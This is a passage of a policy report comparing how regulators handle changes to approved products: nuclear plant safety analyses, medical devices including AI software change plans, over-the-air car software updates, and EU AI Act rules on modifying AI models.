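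The case against using a risk model is that it leaves out whatever its developers didn't think of, and operators would be using it to assess their own changes. NRC might have accepted the model for a different kind of decision. An inspector who doubts an engineer's written reasoning can ask the engineer about it, but checking a disputed risk estimate requires a specialist who can examine the model's inputs and logic, and NRC is losing specialists.

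### Approving a process instead of each method

The other amendment concerns the calculation methods in the safety report. An invented example shows why NRC guards them closely. Suppose the fuel's metal casing must stay below 1,200 °C in an accident, and the method in the report predicts 1,150 °C. A newer computer program predicts 1,050 °C for the same accident. If the operator could switch methods freely, it could then raise the reactor's output until the new program predicted 1,180 °C and still claim to be within the limit. The old method would predict 1,280 °C, assuming the same 130-degree rise.

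If the new program is accurate, the old method was wasting capacity, but if it underestimates the temperature by more than 20 degrees, the casing exceeds its limit. For this reason, NRC's staff in 1997 rejected comparisons between results from two different methods and required an operator to use one valid method for the plant both before and after the change. The 1999 rule then allowed what the Commission called "only a small degree of flexibility" where new results were less cautious.

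NRC now thinks this discourages operators from adopting better tools, because switching even to more accurate software usually requires an amendment. Under the proposal, an operator could set up a programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, validation compares its predictions with experiments, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the predictions could be. Once NRC had approved the programme, the operator could change a method within its scope without an amendment if the new method met the programme's criteria.

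In the example, the operator would have to compare the new computer program's predictions with experiments on overheated fuel. If the experiments showed that the predictions could be 40 degrees too low, a sound programme wouldn't let the operator rely on a result of 1,180 °C. Such a programme is a change plan approved in advance, similar to the one US regulators use for some medical software. The NRC says reactor types and physical processes differ too much for a single generic programme, so it would have to approve a tailored one for each evaluation method.

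The proposal makes most sense for new reactor designs. Their developers often lack experimental data when they apply for a licence, and some build test reactors to collect it. Under the proposal, they could refine their methods as results came in, without going back to the NRC each time. For an old plant with stable methods, the benefit is smaller, mainly fewer amendments.

The arrangement depends on a demanding NRC review of the programme, because the agency would no longer examine each new method before use. A weak acceptance criterion would let through every poor method that met it. The proposal, as NRC describes it, reduces this danger by basing the depth of checking on the risk from the model or simulation and by limiting each approval to a particular use.

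The same package would also relax the rules for plants that use a standard design certified by NRC, which have an extra layer of protected design information. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that NRC drew on experience from building two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, where some of the changes that needed approval "may not have been important to safety". Requiring approval for such changes is the unnecessary-review error, which is particularly costly when a construction crew is waiting.

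### Where the proposal stands

The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and took comments until 31 August. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that a final rule was likely in December. Nieh told reporters in July that the commissioners might consider it around the end of the year or early in 2027.

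In October NRC finalised a different rule under the same executive order, which lets applicants for commercial reactor licences reuse test data from the energy and defence departments. The objections are relevant to section 50.59. FedScoop reports that opponents feared the rule would end independent civilian oversight and lower safety standards, and that sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department. NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added wording to confirm that safety standards hadn't changed.

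That reply wouldn't work as well for the changes to section 50.59. An applicant for a new reactor still needs a licence from NRC, whatever data it uses. The amendments to section 50.59 are meant to let more changes go ahead without an application, so NRC's independent check would consist of approving the model or programme beforehand and inspecting some of the results. Nieh has acknowledged that the reforms will need the right staff skills and internal management, although his stated worry was that operators might find approved programmes too difficult to use.

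## Medical devices, where a change plan can be approved in advance

American medical software offers a working precedent for NRC's proposal to approve a programme once and then let operators change their methods within it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another filing. FDA proposed such plans in 2019 for machine-learning software, which manufacturers want to retrain as they collect new data. Under its ordinary rules, many of those updates would need another review.

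The ordinary rules depend on the device's risk. A high-risk device, such as an implantable defibrillator, needs premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices that need a review get a clearance called a 510(k), after a section of the law. For this, the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can go through De Novo classification instead.

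### Graded filings for high-risk devices

Section 814.39 of the federal device regulations requires a supplement, an application to amend the approval, for a change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies. Unlike NRC's test, its wording has no allowance for minimal effects. Instead, there are several types of filing, and less risky changes get a quicker review or none.

| Filing | Changes it covers | When the manufacturer may make the change | If FDA never replies |
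|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | A new use, or a significant change in design or performance, that needs substantial clinical data | After approval | The change waits |
| 180-day supplement | Other significant changes to design, materials, software or labelling | After approval | The change waits |
| Real-time supplement | Minor changes that the manufacturer and FDA review together, usually in a meeting | After approval | The change waits |
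| Special supplement | Stronger safety labelling or extra quality controls | Once FDA acknowledges the filing as a special supplement | The change waits for the acknowledgement |
| 30-day notice | Changes to manufacturing methods that affect safety or effectiveness | 30 days after FDA receives the notice | The change goes ahead |
| Annual report | Changes that don't affect safety or effectiveness | At once | The change stays in place |

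The manufacturer decides which filing a change needs, and how soon FDA can correct a mistake depends on the filing. If FDA finds a 30-day notice inadequate, the manufacturer has to submit a 135-day supplement, which can extend the wait from one month to more than four. With an annual report, FDA may not learn of a misclassified change until a year after it took effect, though that is sooner than the two years NRC allows. Some changes never reach FDA, and FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* gives the example of a new label colour.

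The special supplement lets a manufacturer make changes that improve safety while FDA is still reviewing them. Under FDA's standard conditions of approval, it covers changes to labelling, quality control and manufacturing processes, but not to design, circuitry or software. The manufacturer may add a test but not replace an approved one. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault in a defibrillator's software can therefore warn doctors before FDA approves the new warning, but a software correction that affects safety has to go through an ordinary supplement.

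The regulations also allowed a limited form of advance approval long before anyone proposed change plans for AI. A manufacturer that wants to extend a device's expiry date must normally submit a supplement. But if FDA has already approved the protocol for testing how the device ages, the manufacturer can run the tests, extend the date and include the change in its next periodic report.

### When a moderate-risk device needs a new clearance

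Under section 807.81(a)(3) of the regulations, the manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. Examples in FDA's guidance include significant changes in design, material, energy source or manufacturing process. Moving a device from prescription to over-the-counter sale also requires a new 510(k).

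The manufacturer applies the test itself. If it concludes that a change falls below the threshold, it records its reasoning in its quality system (the internal design and production procedures, which FDA can inspect) and sends FDA nothing. If the change is above the threshold, the manufacturer must wait for clearance, and a lack of response from FDA doesn't count as clearance. There is no intermediate option, since makers of cleared devices don't file the annual reports required for high-risk devices.

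FDA's 2017 guidance requires a submission if a change could have a significant effect or the manufacturer intended it to, even when the manufacturer's own tests show no such effect, according to Sidley (2017), a law firm. HSE takes a similar position offshore. Sidley adds that a change that could make a device significantly safer also needs a new 510(k). This requirement makes sense because a manufacturer can be wrong about which changes make a device safer.

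The 510(k) rule deals better with small changes adding up than section 50.59 does for nuclear plants. In a 1997 memo, FDA told device makers to compare each changed device with the one FDA last cleared, and to file when the changes together are significant. Suppose a rise of 2 percentage points in a glucose meter's average error would be significant. If the manufacturer makes three design changes that each add 0.8 points, none is significant alone, but the third brings the total rise since clearance to 2.4 points, so the manufacturer must file. This works only if the manufacturer keeps track of the total, because it doesn't notify FDA of the first two changes.

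### How long a review takes

FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry in return for user fees. Under the agreement that runs to September 2027, it aims to decide 95 per cent of 510(k)s within 90 days, not counting days when it is waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. FDA and the industry also share a goal of averaging 112 days per 510(k), including those waiting days. For 180-day supplements, FDA aims to decide 95 per cent within 180 days, again excluding waiting days.

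These goals suit a manufacturer that redesigns a product every few years. A company that retrains its software every three months and submits an update on 1 March could expect a decision around 21 June, three weeks after the next version was ready.

Meeting the goals also depends on FDA having enough staff. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time employees. The department said the cuts wouldn't affect device reviewers, but it did not say the same about the administrative staff who support them.

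### Heart devices changed by supplement

The best evidence on lightly reviewed changes comes from implantable heart devices, mainly pacemakers, defibrillators and the leads that connect them to the heart. In *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways, 1979–2012*, published in JAMA in 2014, Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim counted every approval in that period. FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. About 37 per cent of the supplements changed the device's design.

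Approvals stayed in use in this way for a median of 15 years. A new model implanted in 2012 could have been approved based on a trial of a much older one, though the doctor might reasonably have assumed that the manufacturer had tested the new model in patients. Rome and colleagues also looked at 64 of the 180-day supplements that FDA approved from 2010 to 2012, and only 15 (23 per cent) included new clinical data from patients.

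FDA approved two defibrillator leads, Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St Jude Medical's Riata, as supplements to earlier approvals, and neither manufacturer had first tested its lead in a human trial. Medtronic's lead was thinner than its predecessors and fractured more often, which could cause painful unnecessary shocks or stop the defibrillator from working. Medtronic withdrew it in 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. The wires in Riata leads could wear through the insulation from the inside, which led to a recall in 2011. Removing a lead is risky, so many patients had to keep one they knew might fail.

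These cases don't show that supplements are more dangerous than original applications. Rome and colleagues counted approvals and didn't compare the two routes' failure rates. Two bad leads among thousands of supplements could be a low failure rate, although a single one did great harm.

Also, a trial probably would not have caught the problem. Suppose an old lead fractures in 0.5 per cent of patients a year and a new one in 1.5 per cent. In a trial that followed 200 patients with each lead for a year, there would be on average one fracture with the old lead and three with the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 200,000 patients, the new lead would cause 2,000 extra fractures a year. Careful monitoring after approval is more likely to reveal such a fault, and Rome and colleagues concluded that the small amount of clinical data made this monitoring especially important.

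Defenders of quick supplements reply that manufacturers also use them for safety fixes. If every design change needed a new trial, a manufacturer that found a weakness in its insulation would have to keep selling the weak version, or nothing, until the trial finished. This is a good argument for quickly reviewing corrections of known faults, but a weaker one for changes like the thinner lead, whose main attraction was that it was easier to implant. Section 814.39 provides separate filings for these two kinds of change only in labelling, quality controls and manufacturing, so a design change that corrects a fault and one that adds a convenience can both be filed as 180-day supplements.

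### What a change plan contains

In December 2022, Congress gave FDA explicit authority to approve or clear change plans, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA calls these predetermined change control plans. Under the section, a change that is consistent with an approved or cleared plan does not need the usual supplement or new 510(k).

FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer therefore can't get a poor algorithm authorised by promising to improve it later. For a cleared device, the planned versions must also remain substantially equivalent to the predicate.

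Section 515C applies to all devices, but FDA has gone furthest with AI. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for AI-enabled software should contain. The current edition dates from August 2025 and, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), contains the same decision procedure and six worked examples. FDA's guidance on plans for devices in general was still a draft in May 2026. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider has determined in advance (*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*).

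A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether the software will update itself, and whether every customer will get the same version. FDA is willing to consider plans for software that keeps learning in use, but suggests that manufacturers limit how far it can change. A manufacturer that adapted an algorithm to each of 50 hospitals would have 50 baselines to track after one update.

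The modification protocol is the method for making and testing the changes. It covers four subjects.

| Subject | What the manufacturer commits to |
|---|---|
| Data | How it will collect and label new data, and keep test cases away from the people and software doing the training |
| Retraining | Which parts of the algorithm may change, and what prompts retraining |
| Performance | The study design, the statistical tests and the pass mark for each change |
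| Updates | How it will install the new version, tell users, change the labelling and watch for problems |

The protocol should also state that if a change fails a test, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Without this condition, it could repeat a test until a version passed by luck.

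FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the version before it. Suppose an algorithm detects 90 per cent of tumours and an update passes if it loses no more than 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and detection would fall to 82.5 per cent. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because it would be 3 points below it.

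The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients, and how the planned tests deal with those risks. It also covers how one change affects another and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them. Section 50.59 has no such requirement for nuclear plants, though a device maker can meet this requirement only because it has listed its changes beforehand.

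FDA reviews the plan as part of an application for the device, so the manufacturer has to use a route that requires an affirmative decision from FDA. A 30-day notice can't establish a plan, because under that procedure a change can go ahead if FDA doesn't respond. If FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and FDA may still authorise the device. Changing an authorised plan usually requires a new submission.

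### What falls outside a plan

Before each change, the manufacturer checks whether the description includes the change and whether it has followed the protocol. If both are true, the manufacturer documents the change in its quality system and releases it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, which in most cases will mean a new submission. FDA uses hypothetical devices to illustrate which changes qualify.

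| Device | Change within the plan | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining reduces false alarms, and sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original | The retrained model can also predict instability in advance, and the manufacturer wants to claim this |
| Skin lesion software | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | It uses images from a thermal camera, or patients use it themselves |
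| Ventilator settings software | Retraining improves the advice for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | It misses fewer misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines | It also detects collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example shows how strictly FDA reads the protocol. The manufacturer makes a change that FDA foresaw, but it needs a new submission because it checks the results against a different standard of truth. The alarm example is harder to plan for, because the company carries out the planned retraining and the device gains an ability that the company didn't expect. FDA must review that ability before the company can offer it as a use of the device.

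A change plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA thinks most changes to the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients a device is for, are too hard to judge beforehand. But Jessica Paulsen of FDA said the agency had authorised "a handful, at least", of these changes, such as naming an additional compatible device or adding a human genetic variant, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

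The ICH procedure for medicines excludes any change that would need new clinical evidence. FDA's approach to AI software is more permissive. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer collects new clinical data on patients after authorisation, then checks the results against criteria that FDA has already accepted to decide whether to release the new version.

### A lung-scan algorithm updated under its plan

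Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from similar diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA.

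The original version used only the scan. IMVARIA added a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined the two models' results. When these details are missing, the software uses the original version. FDA's guidance gives a new input such as age as an example of a suitable planned change, but adding a new model is a much bigger change than retraining an old one.

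The plan required the new version to meet the same statistical targets as the original and to be no more than an agreed margin worse than it. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Original version | New version | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
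| Patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The margin was 10 percentage points, so the lower end of each interval had to stay above −10. The lower ends were −1.2 and −0.5, both well above that limit. The plan didn't require an improvement, and the study doesn't establish one, because the difference between the two versions was too small to rule out chance. They agreed on 96.7 per cent of patients.

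A 10-point margin is generous. If a new version had identified only 30 of the 83 patients, its sensitivity would have been 4.8 points lower. With the same uncertainty as in the real comparison, the interval would have reached about −9.6, and the version would still have passed. IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for the original version's performance, which on these 300 patients was 31.0 per cent, exactly 10 points below the estimate. A margin set this way widens as the original study gets smaller, so having less evidence about the first version allows a larger drop in performance.

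The fixed targets limit this. The study tested whether sensitivity was above 30 per cent and whether specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly cleared, was above 80 per cent. To meet the sensitivity target at the usual level of statistical significance, a version would have to identify at least 33 of the 83 patients with the disease. The version that found 30 would fail this test, although it would pass the comparison with the original. The fixed target therefore protects patients better here than the comparison does, if the company applies it to the whole group.

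The choice of patients is an acknowledged weakness. The same 300 had already been used to validate the original version, so this wasn't an independent test. Neither version had trained on them, but if a company tried ten candidate updates on the same patients and kept the best, some of its apparent success would be luck. The data came from registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so they may not reflect current patients. FDA asks manufacturers how they will add to or replace older data to address this problem.

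An update can also pass the overall test without helping every group of patients. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75 per cent of the expected value, both versions identified only 11.8 per cent of those with the disease. These patients have milder or earlier disease and could gain most from an early diagnosis.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision, and that such improvements could previously take years to reach patients. They don't report how long this update took. Their argument is strongest for small changes, where the old and new versions disagree about few patients. If the versions had disagreed about a third of patients, a good score on old cases would have been weaker evidence of how doctors and patients would fare with the new one.

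### What FDA sees afterwards

Once FDA has authorised a plan, the rule for changes within it is close to a record-keeping rule. The manufacturer keeps the test results that it would otherwise have sent to FDA. If it later applies for a change outside the plan, it summarises the updates it has made, but FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. An error in applying the protocol could therefore go unnoticed unless an inspector finds it or the device's performance gets visibly worse.

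Section 515C still lets FDA require a manufacturer to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. FDA also recommends that the labelling describe each update, the device's current performance and the data behind it, so that hospitals at least know the software has changed. The public summary of the device should outline the planned changes and tests, though the manufacturer can leave out trade secrets.

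If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seek an injunction or seize the product. FDA must also refuse a plan for a high-risk device if the manufacturer's production controls don't meet the regulations, and it may refuse one for a moderate-risk device if the failings could seriously endanger health. This is sensible because, under a plan, the company's quality system does work that FDA's reviewers would otherwise do.

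Section 515C also stops changes made under one company's plan from lowering the standard for others. A competitor may use as its predicate only the version that FDA reviewed, without updates made under the plan, unless FDA has cleared those updates in a later submission. If Fibresolve's sensitivity had fallen within the permitted margin, a rival product would still have to match the original version without such a clearance.

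## Road vehicles updated over the air

Carmakers send new software to cars their customers already own, and some do so every month or two. They rarely know a year ahead what the updates will contain, so a change plan of the kind FDA approves would cover few of them. Regulators who apply the UN's vehicle rules instead audit the company's procedure for sorting updates, leave most updates to the company's judgement, and review only those that affect something they have already tested.

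### A certificate for the company and an approval for the model

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs type approval to sell a new model. An authority, or a laboratory working for it, tests a representative vehicle, and the company may then sell every car it builds to the same specification. Braking, steering and lighting each have their own approval, with set tests and pass marks. The baseline document is the information package, the file the company submits to the authority.

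The UN (2021) extended this system to software updates in Regulation 156, and the EU has since added it to the requirements for approving whole vehicles. The company first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for checking, recording and delivering updates. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority, RDW, or a designated laboratory audits the system, and RDW issues the certificate. The company can apply for approval of a particular model only after receiving the certificate (RDW, *Software updates*).

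A certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check at any time that the company still complies, and can withdraw the certificate if it doesn't. The company must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance, and the authority decides whether to check again. A company that updates a model every month releases 36 updates over a three-year certificate, so the audit has to give the authority enough reason to trust updates that haven't been written yet.

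When a company's certificate expires, its approved models keep their approval, so it could go on selling them. It couldn't launch a new model, because the application for approval must include a valid certificate.

### What the company decides about each update

Before releasing an update, the company must assess whether the update affects any type-approved system, including the parameters on which the authority approved that system. It must also assess whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that were missing or switched off at the time of approval, considering, among other things, whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification".

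A separate assessment covers any other system needed for safe operation, and any function that has changed since the car was registered. The company must keep a record of every update, including those it considers trivial. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the record to include the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the company sought an approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. An authority can ask to see the records, but the company doesn't have to submit them for each update. The regulation doesn't provide for a public count.

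The regulation also provides for an identification number that links a car's software to a particular approval. The certification company UL gives the example of steering, which comes under UN Regulation 79. The number would begin with "RX79", and the rest would identify the version of the steering software. Anyone with the right equipment can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer must change it when a modification leads to an extended or new approval.

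### A media player and a set of brakes

Suppose a carmaker has two updates ready on 1 March. One stops the media player from freezing, and the other changes the anti-lock brake software so that the car stops in a shorter distance.

| Step | Media player | Brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the systems affected | The media player, with no effect on other systems | The braking system |
| Compare with the approval | The approved test results still describe the car | The authority tested the car with the old software |
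| Tell the authority | Nothing to send | Notify the change and send revised documents |
| Wait for the authority | No wait | The authority accepts that the car still complies, or asks for a further test report |
| Identification number | Unchanged | New number with the extended approval |
| Release | 1 March | After the authority extends the approval |

The company must submit the braking update to the authority even though it makes the car safer, just as a change that makes a medical device safer may need a new clearance. The rules on modifications in Regulation 156 set no deadline for the authority's answer, so the company can't give its customers a firm date.

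For both updates, the company must check that the software suits the target cars, and be able to tell drivers what it will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable meanwhile. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Few of the other industries could meet this condition. A chemical plant, for example, can't undo a change to its pipework in a few minutes.

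The two examples are easy to classify. It would be harder to classify an update that extends an electric car's range by recovering more energy when the driver lifts off the accelerator. The battery engineers might see it as an efficiency measure, but it also changes how the car slows down. The regulation requires a process for finding such dependencies between systems. This is a sensible defence against the kind of mistake that cracked the Flixborough reactor, but it still relies on someone noticing the connection.

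If nobody recognised that an update affected a car's approval, the software identification number would stay the same and the car would appear to match its approval. An authority with reason to check could discover the error by comparing the software with the manufacturer's register, which must list the versions behind each number and data for detecting alterations.

### Cars that have already left the factory

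Type approval was designed for new cars, and it fits awkwardly with software that changes after a car is registered. For example, if a manufacturer stops building a model in 2026 and improves its brakes with a software update in 2028, it would need to extend the approval of a model that is no longer in production.

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN vehicle documents, lists a May 2026 proposal to amend 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering. The proposal would let companies obtain approvals that distinguish the software of registered cars from that of new ones, and would clarify that approvals for registered cars can be extended after production ends. Separate amendments to Regulation 156, which introduce requirements for using the identification number, became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). The session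 report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) shows that the carmakers' association OICA has doubted the value of writing rules on the number into every regulation.

Governments also disagree about whether one authority should rely on another's audit. Germany reported a case in which one authority had issued the certificate and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. It proposed that one authority do both. Britain replied in a paper that this would have huge consequences for companies that deal with several authorities, and that general quality standards such as ISO 9001 impose no such condition. By May 2026 Britain had joined Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in submitting a proposal on the subject. An authority that accepts another's certificate relies on the other's audit for every later update that the company classes as minor.

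### China: every update filed, some approved

China's industry ministry, MIIT, sees more of the minor updates because its 2021 policy on connected cars requires carmakers to file updates with it before carrying them out. China also uses this filing procedure for some AI services. The policy responded partly to the risk that updates could change a car's functions and performance, according to China Electronics News' *开展准入管理 推动智能网联汽车产业创新发展* (2021).

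| Kind of update | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Any update | File it with MIIT |
| Changes technical parameters for safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection | Also declare the change to MIIT in advance |
| Adds or updates an autonomous driving function | Wait for MIIT's approval |
| Corrects a safety defect | Also file a recall with the market regulator, SAMR |

In China, a company must therefore file a media-player fix with the ministry, though the filing requirement does not oblige it to wait for a reply. A European company would only record the fix.

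MIIT and SAMR tightened the system in a joint notice of 25 February 2025, which CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall* summarises. The notice mainly covers "combined driver assistance", which can steer and brake while the driver is still responsible for watching the road. Its annex, the Chinese government's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, equates this with Level 2 on the national scale of driving automation.

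For these systems, the annex requires the car to detect when drivers stop paying attention, and forbids names or advertising that suggest the car drives itself. During the early period of sales, companies must run further tests under the regulators' supervision, concentrating on accidents, defects and other dangerous situations. Before each update, they must tell the owner what it will change and get the owner's confirmation. They must also file updates with both regulators through separate systems.

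S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates* reported that updates related to autonomous driving would now need approval. The 2021 policy already required this, and the annex's section on updates to cars with Level 2 systems refers to filing. Whether a system counts as assistance or autonomy therefore has a large effect on a company's timetable. The distinction depends on who is responsible for the driving, so a carmaker could greatly extend what its system does in city traffic and still only have to file the update, as long as the driver must supervise.

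The 2025 notice also aims to stop companies from using updates to conceal defects or avoid liability. A company that quietly corrects a fault avoids a public recall, but owners who put off the update don't learn that their car is dangerous. SAMR and MIIT's *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (August 2025) goes further on driver monitoring. It bars companies from letting the owner or the car's software switch the monitoring off, and announces a special investigation into systems that monitor drivers inadequately.

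The following month Xiaomi filed a recall of 116,887 SU7 cars with SAMR because the cars' motorway assistance might not recognise or respond adequately to some extreme situations. The company corrected the fault over the air. The oldest cars dated from February 2024, about 19 months earlier.

### The United States: the regulator acts after release

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards instead of obtaining type approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some cars after they go on sale. No rule requires a company to file an ordinary software update. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and carry out a recall, which for software usually means another update.

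Over-the-air updates allow rapid improvement. In May 2018 the magazine Consumer Reports found that a Tesla Model 3 needed 152 feet (46 metres) to stop from 60 miles an hour. Tesla sent out new software for the anti-lock brakes, and the car stopped in 133 feet (41 metres) in a new test days later. Under the UN rules, Tesla would have had to notify the authority that approved the car's brakes first.

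Over-the-air updating allows faults to spread quickly. Tesla's recall report to NHTSA in October 2021 describes an update that made some cars warn of collisions, or brake, when there was no danger.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Tesla released the update to drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" software |
| 24 October | Drivers reported false warnings, and Tesla halted the update and switched off emergency braking on affected cars |
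| 25 October | Tesla began sending out a correction |
| 29 October | Tesla reported the recall, by which time all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the correction |

Tesla corrected the fault two days after release, which is faster than any review described so far, and it knew of no crashes or injuries. However, the fault was obvious to drivers, and Tesla had no reason to dispute it.

Another Tesla recall took much longer because the company had intended the behaviour. From October 2020, the same test software let cars roll slowly through some junctions where the law required a full stop. After NHTSA raised the matter in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and remove the function, about 15 months after introducing it. Drivers were unlikely to report intended behaviour as a malfunction. An authority that had to approve the function beforehand would probably have refused it.

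NHTSA has also questioned whether Tesla treated a safety correction as a routine improvement. In September 2021, while the agency was investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles, Tesla sent out an update that helped its Autopilot driver-assistance system detect emergency lights at night, but didn't file a recall. NHTSA wrote the next month to ask why, and reminded Tesla that an update correcting a safety defect requires one. The change may well have been sound, but without a recall the company has no formal duty to notify owners, and NHTSA has no remedy to check.

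The investigation led to a recall of just over two million cars in December 2023, 28 months after it opened. Tesla used a software update to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after cars that had received it crashed.

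## What AI laws require when a model changes

AI developers can replace a product for every user within days, much as Tesla did with its brake software. By December 2026 the EU, China and three American states had laws covering changes to AI models. As written, none of these laws requires developers to get a regulator's acceptance before updating a general-purpose model that is already available. The laws differ mainly in who must be told about an update, how soon, and who decides whether it is large enough to report.

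Suppose a large American developer released a model in December 2026 that it had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (the usual measure of how much computing went into a model). By 1 March 2027 it has a new version ready, made by post-training, which means further training of an existing model, for instance by rewarding good answers. The extra training took 10²⁵ operations, 5 per cent of the original number. The new version writes better software and, in the developer's own tests, finds more security holes.

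### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for uses of AI and another for models. Under the rules for uses, systems that do things such as sort job applications or judge creditworthiness count as high-risk. Before the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can do so, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

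Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, the system "shall undergo a new conformity assessment procedure in the event of a substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on sale that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

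The provider applies this test itself, and the wording could lead to the same argument that NRC had over "may be increased". The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected". The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which is explanatory and not binding, refers to a change "which may affect the compliance" of the system, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A recruitment company that switched its tool to the updated model might reasonably believe that the switch did not affect compliance, but it could hardly deny that it might.

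After a substantial modification, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, but for recruitment and most other high-risk uses the provider does this assessment itself and signs a new declaration. An outside assessor, called a notified body, takes part only for some biometric systems and for certain products such as medical devices. If a notified body has certified a biometric system, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment.

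For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the original assessment and its documents. The exemption resembles FDA's change plans, but FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising the device. Under the AI Act, the provider of a recruitment tool both writes and assesses the plan.

A customer can also take on these duties. A bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought becomes the provider under Article 25, and so does a company that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, therefore treats modifications that may create new obligations separately from substantial modification of a system that is already high-risk.

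None of these rules applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except for systems meant for public authorities. An owner that wants to stay outside the rules therefore has a reason to leave an old system alone or to describe a redesign as minor.

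### General-purpose models in the EU

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The imaginary model's training used twenty times that number. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer doesn't need a reply before releasing the model.

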